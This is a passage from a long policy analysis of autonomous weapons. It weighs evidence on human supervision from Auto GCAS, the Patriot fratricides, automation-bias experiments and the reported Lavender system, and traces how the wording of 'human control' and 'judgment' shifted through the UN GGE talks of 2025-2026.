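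A target-seeking shell has only the task, so it will attack an object with the right readings even if that no longer helps to protect the bridge. Corn wants officials to define both a task and a purpose for every autonomous weapon, but mainly so that lawyers can review the design and commanders know when they may use it. A machine that could work from the purpose would narrow the difference, but it would have to weigh many more factors, and Cook points out that the more factors a system considers, the harder its reactions are for people to predict.

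If the machine cannot fill in what the order leaves out, the commander might try to write a more complete order. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" before they deploy autonomous systems, setting out what a system may and must not do. The idea is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to decide. Devitt wants commanders to prepare with experts and simulations, watching fast systems slowed down and slow systems sped up so that they can think through decisions at a human pace.

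This would probably produce better settings than an officer could choose in a hurry. But Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has often disappointed. There is a good deal of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and the documents cannot cover every combination of illness and treatment. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a smaller set of functions for which planning is feasible. That is another argument for narrow limits, and it gives little support to using a weapon that searches a wide area for days.

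The medical comparison also makes a control directive seem more adaptable than it is. When an advance care directive does not fit the situation, a doctor or relative can ask what the patient would have wanted, but nobody interprets a control directive once the weapon is out of contact. Devitt notes that the system cannot change its mind about the agreement or deviate from its authorised actions.

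That is partly an advantage, because a machine will not exceed its limits out of anger or revenge, as soldiers sometimes have. But it also cannot tell the commander that the order looks wrong. A soldier who reaches the valley and finds a bus where the tanks should be can hold fire, radio back and ask whether the order still stands. If the commander insists on attacking the passengers, the soldier can refuse. Engineers can program a weapon to request instructions, but only in situations that they have anticipated and its sensors can detect. If the bus matches the profile for a tank, the weapon will not send a request.

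Not every soldier can question an order so usefully. The gunner behind the hill can ask whether the coordinates are right but cannot see the bus either, while a scout on the ridge can. If the commander keeps a scout there, using a target-seeking shell doesn't take away anyone's chance to object, because the scout can still report the bus before the gunners fire. If the army stops posting scouts because the shells can find tanks by themselves, the commander may not hear about the bus until after the attack.

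## How well people supervise automated weapons

A scout on the ridge can save the bus passengers only if the scout notices the bus and the gunners listen. Supporters of human control tend to assume that a person would notice the bus, and supporters of autonomy tend to assume the same of a sensor. Accident records and experiments give some idea of when each assumption holds.

### Taking the controls from a pilot

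The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has the best safety record of any automation in this debate. Shapiro explains how it works in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, it warns the pilot, and if the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a steep climb. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not interfere with normal flying, and prevent collisions. The pilot can override it, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

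The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision avoidance system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary gave those figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s.

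The counts differ partly because calling something a "save" requires judging what would otherwise have happened. The Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin accepted only one of the three F-22 cases. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes all three. In one of the disputed cases, from 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending toward the sea when an alarm sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot pulled up without the software taking control. The Safety Center counted this as a save because the pilot would probably not have noticed in time, which would mean the system helped by warning the pilot rather than by taking over.

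The evidence that the system works is strong even without an exact count. In development tests it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which would put the true failure rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence if real emergencies resemble the tests. In one real emergency, a student pilot had passed out during a hard turn and the aircraft was seconds from the ground, so the system took no control away from the pilot. Disoriented pilots better test the claim that more autonomy means less human control, because they are awake and flying the aircraft but wrong about which way it is heading. Their rescues support the point the United States used this system to make in 2018.

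But the system is still a weak guide to targeting, partly because nearly every pilot shares its goal, and partly because a false alarm usually leads only to an unwanted climb. Even so, pilots resisted it at first, not wanting to give up control and fearing nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for American public servants. A false alarm from a weapon can kill someone, so the 13 rescued pilots show that a machine can sometimes be trusted over a person, but not that it can be trusted to choose a target.

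### Mistakes by people in full control

People also kill the wrong people without automation. CNA (2018), a non-profit that analyses military operations, reviewed American experience in Afghanistan and Iraq and found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17%).

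In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province saw four people who seemed to be digging on a ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, and one of the four appeared to have a weapon slung over her back. The commander approved an attack. The people on the ridge were girls cutting grass with sickles. One died and four were wounded.

People can make such mistakes even when they are not rushed. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the video told the crew that children were present, but the crew did not tell the troops on the ground who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties.

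CNA is clearly right to conclude that putting a person in charge of the final decision does not guarantee a good outcome, but the Uruzgan attack also shows that human judgment can help. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in the bright clothing that Afghan women typically wear. They had orders to attack and nobody had told them to look for such clothing, but they recognised what it meant. If the helicopters had fired weapons that only checked for vehicles, the attack might have continued.

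CNA's figures also cannot show that a machine would do better. "About half" is a share of the casualties, so it does not measure how often soldiers identified people correctly. None of the cases involved an autonomous weapon to compare with the soldiers.

From 2009, planners in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan gave more attention to the risks to civilians, placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for heavy weapons, and used surveillance to learn what normal activity looked like in an area. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. Because these changes happened together, the effect of each is unknown. But most of them moved human decisions to an earlier and calmer moment instead of handing them to a machine, which supports Ekelhof's view of control across the targeting process more than it supports the case for autonomous weapons.

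CNA also warns against judging a weapon by its equipment. Drones had sharp cameras and precise missiles, but an earlier study of operations in Afghanistan found that their rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times that of crewed aircraft. CNA blames a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and inadequate procedures, which it says forces accepted because drones had a reputation for precision. The figure applies only to that time and place, but people piloted the drones throughout, so having a human pilot and an accurate weapon was not enough to prevent these incidents.

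CNA recommends that the GGE shift its focus from a process, such as human control, to an outcome, namely fewer unintended engagements. CNA suggests that if autonomous weapons caused fewer unintended engagements than other weapons, commanders might even have a legal duty to use them as a feasible precaution.

This is a sensible test of a weapon's value, but it is hard to apply before anyone has used the weapon. Commanders have to decide whether to fire today, and a rule about outcomes gives them only the results of earlier attacks, perhaps in very different places. CNA still sees a role for process. Its remedies include careful planning, testing and oversight, and it says that human judgment "remains essential".

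### Two aircraft and three deaths

The best-documented evidence against relying on human supervision comes from the Patriot air-defence system. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths (Defense Science Board, 2005). Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

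The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot system classified it as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft's transponder should have answered the battery's electronic query with a friendly code, but it did not reply, probably because of a power failure the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

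The second was a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. According to CNA, Patriot classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into an active mode without checking the track data, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but Patriot had not matched that report to its own track.

These were failures of two different kinds of supervision. A person approved the attack on the Tornado, so keeping a human in the loop did not save it. With the F/A-18, a person only switched the weapon to a mode in which it would fire by itself. Comparing the two with the Uruzgan attack suggests that more time is not enough either:

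| Attack | What people decided | Time available | What the decider did not have or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | To fire | About a minute | A transponder reply and a wider picture of the airspace |
| F/A-18 | To activate automatic firing | System fired seconds after activation | A report that the aircraft was friendly |
| Uruzgan vehicles | To attack, without an automated recommendation | About three and a half hours of watching | A report of children |

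The inquiries disagreed about how many factors were to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the jet's transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board listed the transponder as one of many factors. It found that the criteria for recognising a missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery lacked the codes for a second identification system. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust Patriot, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

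The Defense Science Board similarly criticized the Patriot system as a whole. Patriot operated largely automatically, which might suit a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged.

With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate system will produce a troubling share of false alarms. Suppose it mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. If there were 900 enemy missiles instead, fewer than one warning in 200 would be wrong. A crew that learned to trust the system in a war with 900 missiles would be dangerous in a war with nine, even though the software was equally accurate in both.

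In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, traces Patriot's friendly fire accidents beyond the crews to how the system was developed and how the Army trained and assigned its operators. Hawley describes automation bias as unwarranted reliance on a machine, which leads people to stop monitoring it and accept what it recommends. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify the objects it detected, but developers did not fully fix the problem and training did not account for it. Training relied on routine drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Even the more experienced officers may have lost skills. An Army briefing said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of their skills in following the wider air picture, according to Government Executive's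 *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Hawley calculates that 18% of the American Patriot engagements, two out of only 11, hit friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. CNA's test of outcomes has the same problem, because wars rarely include enough engagements of one kind for a confident comparison.

There is also no record of how a crew with less automation would have performed. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. Patriot software did not make that error, so the incident gives some reason to doubt that such a crew would have done better.

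Patriot's record supports the claim that more autonomy means less human control. As automation took over more of the work, the crews were left to supervise it, and they did not supervise it well. Hawley and the Defense Science Board both recommended giving operators more control over firing decisions through better software, displays and training, and neither concluded that the Army should remove the automation. Their recommendations are close to Shneiderman's argument that automation and human control can increase together, but the inquiries did not test whether the changes would work.

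In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that Patriot's problems are typical. They examined 28 air-defence systems from around the world and several accidents, and concluded that decades of automation had left operators without the understanding or the time to make meaningful decisions. They worry that states have come to treat this reduced role as normal, and that it will set the standard for newer weapons. Their study shows a pattern across many designs, but because it relies on public information and on accidents that attracted attention, it cannot measure how often supervision worked.

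One air-defence accident does not fit the pattern. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. The crew would have done better to trust the system's reading.

### What experiments add

Unlike accident inquiries, experiments can vary the automation while keeping the task the same. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation increased, people performed routine tasks better and had less work to do, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed.

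The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, the second and third of Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan's four stages. For example, a display that highlights an aircraft's speed and height would be safer than a message recommending that the crew fire.

Automation can improve overall results while making people worse at catching errors. Suppose, for illustration, that an unaided crew identifies 90% of contacts correctly. With a computer's advice, it gets 99% right when the computer is right, but only 30% when the computer is wrong. If the computer misidentifies 2% of contacts, the crew gets 97.6% right overall. The crew does better with the computer than without it until the computer's error rate reaches about 13%. An enemy who learns to fool the computer could push the error rate above that level, and the crew would have trouble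 noticing.

The experiments in the meta-analysis were laboratory simulations, so they are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size in combat. They also do not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, since designers may find displays that keep operators informed.

The user's experience with AI also matters. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft in a hypothetical military setting. Some got advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more.

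That pattern is a reason to worry that short training courses might teach operators enough to trust a system but not enough to doubt it. The study does not show this directly, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training them. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions. A professional crew might be more careful, or might trust the machine more after long routine use in which it was nearly always right.

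Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to the decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images in a simulation and had to decide whether each showed enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, which made their decisions much less accurate. The images were deliberately hard to remember, so it was reasonable to be unsure, but the robot's advice contained no useful information.

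Experiments with large language models have had similar results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The researchers gave half of the doctors advice with planted errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, while the others scored about 85%.

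This result suggests that moderate training doesn't remove the problem. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem would arise in practice, because the researchers chose the error rate. The experiment used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Better models should give bad advice less often, but people may be less likely to check a recommendation after a long run of good ones.

### Twenty seconds for each target

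Reports about Israel's Lavender system describe what automation bias might look like in a war. Lavender is a targeting aid, not a weapon. It reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, and officers then decided whether to approve them as targets. This process would have satisfied a rule requiring only that a human authorise each strike.

Yuval Abraham first described the system in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as possible targets early in the war that began in October 2023, and that a check of several hundred names had found it right about 90% of the time. Officers reportedly spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article for the Lieber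 Institute, the US Military Academy's law-of-war center, repeats the main claims and describes the officers' approval as often little more than a rubber stamp.

The Israel Defense Forces dispute this account. In a statement The Guardian published in April 2024, they said they do not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. They described the system in question as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants who could be attacked. They also said analysts must examine each target independently and commanders assess proportionality for each strike.

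Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about what officers did in a secret process. Abraham's sources had direct knowledge but were anonymous, and the Israeli statement describes rules without showing how closely officers followed them.

If the reports are accurate, the human check did very little. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 mistakes, though not everyone on the list was necessarily attacked. Confirming that a target was a man would catch hardly any of these mistakes if nearly all the people wrongly marked were men. The officer would have had the time and the means to refuse, but no information on which to base that decision. The United States illustrated this difference between control and judgment with the example of an operator pressing a button by reflex.

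The number of targets would not explain the haste either. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. Thirty officers could spend ten minutes on each name in the same time. Ten minutes may still be too little for a decision about someone's life, and qualified officers may have been scarce. But people decided how long to spend on each target, and the software did not require that pace.

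People also reportedly set the limits on civilian deaths. According to the Lieber Institute, the rules permitted up to 20 for a low-ranking target and many more for a senior commander, and strikes often hit targets in their family homes. Even a perfectly accurate target list would not have protected those families, so not every death was a failure of the software or of the officers who checked its recommendations.

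The article argues that these accounts challenge the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", because that judgment can become a formality when there are many recommendations. The same could happen under a rule that required a person to approve every target. Signatures and rejection rates would not reveal the problem, since an officer who rejected one name in ten at random would appear careful. A better test would be to add known errors to the list during an exercise, as Qazi and colleagues did with their doctors. If officers approved nearly all of the erroneous names, the armed force would know that its human check was not working.

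## How the choice of terms shapes rules and opinion

An exercise with planted errors can show that officers approve targets without really checking them. Whether those officers have broken a rule depends on its wording. A signature would satisfy a rule that requires a person's approval, but not one that requires a person's judgment. Five wordings have competed in the debate over autonomous weapons:

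- "Meaningful human control", the phrase that Article 36 promoted and many campaigners still use.
- "Appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Pentagon's directive.
- "Effectuating intent", the American argument that a weapon should carry out what its commander wants.
- "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase in the GGE's draft of December 2025.
- "Good faith human judgement and care", which the United States proposed in March 2026.

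### What an army would have to prove

Suppose a target-seeking shell fired at the tank column hits the bus, and an investigator has to decide whether the army broke the rule.

If the rule requires meaningful human control, the army has to show that someone understood this attack and had enough influence over it. The standard for both depends on whose definition the investigator applies. Sharkey's conditions include a quick way to abort, which the shell lacks, so it fails them however careful the commander was. Roff and Moyes put more weight on a person's legal judgment about each attack, so the army might have a defence if the commander knew what was on the road.

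The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the GGE in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This is true if control includes the decision to fire, but doubtful if it means influence after launch, since people can be responsible for firing an unguided shell even though nobody can influence it in flight.

The Pentagon's standard requires most of the proof before the war. Developers have to show that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and if the weapon counts as autonomous, senior officials have to agree. A particular commander may never exercise the judgment that the design allows, so the shell that hit the bus could still meet the standard. The investigator would then have to turn to the directive's rules for users and to IHL to decide whether the commander did anything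 wrong.

The word "appropriate" lets the standard vary. The Lieber Institute article on the American position says that a system shooting down drones under heavy attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition over a city. The article also describes the standard as requiring people to keep the ability to intervene and override when necessary, which the directive does not demand of every weapon. Even sympathetic readers can read into the phrase a requirement that its drafters left out.

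If the rule is about intent, the investigator compares the result with what the commander wanted. Developers and testers must show that the shell reliably attacks tanks and leaves other vehicles alone. The commander must show what the intent was, preferably with an order written before the attack, because a commander whose shell has hit a bus might describe the intent more loosely. The rule doesn't by itself require the intent to be lawful. The United States adds that limit separately by saying the weapon should help the commander comply with IHL.

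Context-appropriate human judgement and control is easier to check, because the drafters attached a list of measures to it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December that uses the initials for lethal autonomous weapon systems, provides that states should:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting its targets, duration, area and number of engagements;
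- prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- ensure that it can be deactivated in time, that it can destroy or disable itself, or both;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

An investigator could check most of these measures against records without knowing what the commander was thinking. But the list sets no numerical limits, so a defined perimeter could enclose four square kilometres or 100. The draft also accepts a self-destruct mechanism in place of timely deactivation, so it would allow a weapon that nobody can call off, which Sharkey would reject.

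"Good faith human judgement and care" is a test of people's conduct. A commander who studied the shell's test results, asked for a fresh report on the road and honestly believed that the road held only tanks would probably pass, even though the passengers are dead. An honest but careless commander would fail, because the phrase requires care as well as good faith. The earlier draft articles by the United States and six other countries contain a similar requirement of good faith and due diligence.

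This is a reasonable way to judge a person, but a poor way to decide which weapons an army may have, because someone could use almost any weapon with care, for example by firing it into an empty desert. The burden of proof may also shift. An army can keep records of search areas and time limits, but outsiders who suspect bad faith would need evidence of what the commander knew.

The wordings sort weapons differently too. Suppose a crew launches an anti-radar missile at an enemy radar it has detected, gunners fire a target-seeking shell at the column, and a loitering munition with an abort command searches 100 square kilometres for tanks for four hours. Nobody can call off the missile or the shell. The three attacks might fare like this:

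| Wording | Anti-radar missile | Target-seeking shell | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Fails Sharkey's conditions; might pass Roff and Moyes's | Fails Sharkey's conditions; might pass Roff and Moyes's | Fails Sharkey's; under Roff and Moyes's, depends on whether four hours can be one attack |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Passes in a semi-autonomous use | Passes in a semi-autonomous use | Can pass, but normally needs senior review |
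| Effectuating intent | Passes if it keeps to the chosen radar | Passes if it rarely mistakes other vehicles for tanks | Hard to prove, because the commander has no particular tank in mind |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Passes if its users can limit its effects to the radar | Passes with a small search area and a way to disarm duds | Doubtful without a smaller area or shorter search |
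| Good faith human judgement and care | Depends on what the crew checked near the radar | Depends on how recent the report on the column was | Depends on why the commander expected tanks and no civilians |

The loitering munition does worst on most of these tests, although it's the only one of the three that a person can stop. The anti-radar missile would have many of the same problems if the crew launched it to look for any radar of a certain type, instead of the one the crew had detected.

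### How "control and human judgment" replaced the longer phrase

The dispute in 2025 was partly about whether existing law requires human control. The United States told the GGE in March 2025 and again in March 2026 that IHL requires neither meaningful human control nor context-appropriate human judgement and control. The Lieber Institute counted more than 70 states at the 2026 session that supported making one of these standards binding.

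Those states didn't necessarily agree on what they were supporting. In September 2025, delegations were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). At the same meeting, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft that contained the phrase. Negotiators often settle a phrase's meaning by drafting the rules around it, so support for a phrase is weak evidence of support for any particular rule.

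The new phrase combined wording from both sides. "Judgement" is the American word, "control" is the campaigners' word, and "context-appropriate" is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". The word "meaningful" was gone. The UNODA (2026) meeting page lists a side event at the GGE's last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The compromise did not satisfy the United States. At the March 2026 session, its delegation refused the term "human control" altogether and proposed good faith human judgement and care instead.

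By the time the GGE met for its final week, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment", so that "human" described only "judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of one of that week's debates, shows why delegations cared about the order.

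Israel supported the change in word order. It argued that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, strongly suggests that people must control the weapon continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through the system's design, the limits they set, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Greece could accept it because the draft made clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

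Portugal argued that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need. It reasoned that people judge what effects to expect from an attack, as Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires, and "measures of control" then put that judgment into effect. By this reasoning, a non-human mechanism such as a timer or a boundary programmed into a munition can be a measure of control, as long as a person decided that it was suitable for the attack.

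The British reply explains well how a limit set in advance can carry out a human decision, but it doesn't answer Bangladesh's worry that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural". For example, an officer who approves the same one-hour timer for every attack has applied a measure of control without judging any of the attacks.

One proposed edit would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. That is a good reason not to require intervention for every weapon, but it hardly applies to a munition that circles for four hours, because people have plenty of time to call it off.

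The ICRC then conceded, in agreement with Switzerland, France and others, that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In its view, IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. On this point the ICRC is close to the United States, which had argued in 2018 that control over a weapon is only a means to lawful use.

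The ICRC and Canada remain far apart on whether the measures should be compulsory. The ICRC wanted every measure on the list to be compulsory and wanted to restore an earlier limit to military objectives by nature. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations and wanted them to depend on the context. If the measures became optional, a delegation could get its preferred term, "control" or "judgment", and still lose most of what it wanted.

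### "Shall", "should" and "and"

The dispute over the word "shall" changed the draft more clearly than the choice between "control" and "judgment" did. The December 2025 draft provided that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, with an exception for training and countermeasures. On the morning of 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, so the chair removed the paragraph and suggested that future negotiations might take it up. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the loss.

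The paragraph disappeared because delegations could not agree on how firmly to forbid armies from stockpiling unlawful weapons. Nobody in that exchange had to argue that armies should be free to do so.

Replacing "and/or" with "and" can change which weapons a rule covers. The GGE's November 2024 text described a system that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The December 2025 draft covers only systems that do all three. Suppose a drone operator marks ten vehicles as tanks and a munition then chooses which one to hit. The munition selects a target but arguably doesn't identify one, so it could fall under the first text but not the second.

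The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that the GGE spent two years debating whether "identify" belonged in the description and gave far less attention to the meaning of "select". Yet which weapons the description covers depends mostly on what "select" means. Leaving the word vague may have helped the delegations agree, since each could read its own view into it.

### The report adopted on 4 September 2026

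The GGE adopted its final report by consensus. The report is officially dated 4 September, but the chair suggested that the group "stop the clock" and continue that evening, and Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

Hours before the adoption, he put on record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. The description depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or its designers' purpose. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but did not adopt them. The United Nations transcript of his remarks is also machine-made, so its exact wording may be unreliable, but the main points are clear.

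The GGE's description does not depend on intention, as the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does. Under the GGE's description, a manufacturer could not exempt a loitering munition from the rules by saying it was built for targets chosen by an operator, if the munition can also find its own.

The report makes an exception when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. The chair's example was a particular formation that those people have identified. A category such as "any tank in the valley" is not a specific group, because the system then selects which tanks to attack.

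That line is nearly the same as the Pentagon's, so the target-seeking shell and the anti-radar missile can again fall on either side, depending on how people use them. The loitering munition searching for any tank fits the description.

It is unclear how a description based on capability can have an exception based on use, because a shell has the same capability whoever fires it and whatever the target. The chair asked delegations to read the two parts together and consistently, which leaves lawyers to settle some of the interpretation later. The most sensible reading may be that the exception applies to a particular attack. An army deciding whether to test or legally review the shell would then have to treat it as an autonomous weapon, since nobody can know at that stage which formations gunners will identify.

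The exception also assumes that the weapon attacks the group that people chose. CNAS describes an American missile, the Army Tactical Missile System, that was designed to carry six submunitions as far as 190 miles, where each would search for an armoured vehicle to attack. Staff might identify a tank formation at that distance, but before the missile arrived, the formation could leave and a different unit's vehicles could take its place. The submunitions could not distinguish these vehicles from the intended ones. The weapon would still fall outside the description because people had determined the group, even though it attacked a different one.

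### What Turkey and the campaigners think it means

Turkey joined the consensus on terms it set out shortly before the adoption. In its understanding, the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It read "must" in the text as reflecting only duties that each state already has, which is of some importance to Turkey because it has not joined Additional Protocol I.

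Stop Killer Robots gave a different account. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the report affirms the need for substantial human control and called this the decisive point, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), a German-language Swiss news article.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Substantial control need not be constant or direct, and the ICRC had said that same week that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. Turkey was therefore rejecting a requirement that many supporters of human control had not asked for. The main disagreement is over whether the report adds anything to the law. A Lieber Institute commentary supports Turkey's view, concluding that the report does little more than restate IHL.

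Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but called the text "significantly watered down" and listed what had gone:

- references to design and development;
- international law beyond IHL;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

It blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on the changes.

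Some of these deletions matter more than others. Under the December draft, states would have had to take the prohibitions and required measures into account when designing and developing weapons, as well as when using them. Without that requirement, an engineer could more easily leave control to the commander, who might then get a shell whose target profile nobody can adjust. But the report still covers legal reviews, which are supposed to catch unlawful weapons before use. Removing predictability and explainability from the text could matter most for munitions that use machine learning.

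It is somewhat unclear how much the reference to international law shrank. Human Rights Watch says that only IHL is left. But according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, the chair spoke of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict" when he presented the report to the committee preparing the treaty's Review Conference. That phrase may be slightly wider than IHL, because some human rights law applies in wartime. Neither phrase would clearly cover police use of such a weapon outside armed conflict.

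### Two years to "develop" an instrument

The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday 21 November. Campaigners wanted it to give the GGE one year to negotiate a binding protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out beforehand. The UN Secretary-General had asked states to finish a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

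States agreed on two more years of work. According to Anews, a Turkish news site, a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the task was to "elaborate" an instrument and that a binding one was still possible.

Delegations again disagreed over the verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, quotes the conference's president as saying that some delegations objected to "negotiate", so participants settled on "develop". According to RTS, most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one.

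Experts may spend their days arguing over drafts whether they are developing an instrument or negotiating one. But the campaigners failed to get a decision about the result. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed states to aim for binding rules. Under the mandate to develop an instrument, a government can take part for two years and then propose a political declaration instead.

The mandate still goes further than the one agreed at the last Review Conference. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that states then agreed to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" over ten days in 2022. From 2023 the GGE had to formulate "elements of an instrument", and it must now produce the instrument itself. A campaigner could fairly answer that three mandates in five years have produced no binding rule. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed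 to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

A non-binding instrument could still have some effect. A researcher at SIPRI argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that governments do not really face a choice between a treaty and nothing, because they are considering a range of options. A shared description of an autonomous weapon, for instance, could guide national rules even if no treaty contained it. States that think such weapons are unacceptable will find this less reassuring, since a government can abandon a voluntary rule whenever it likes.

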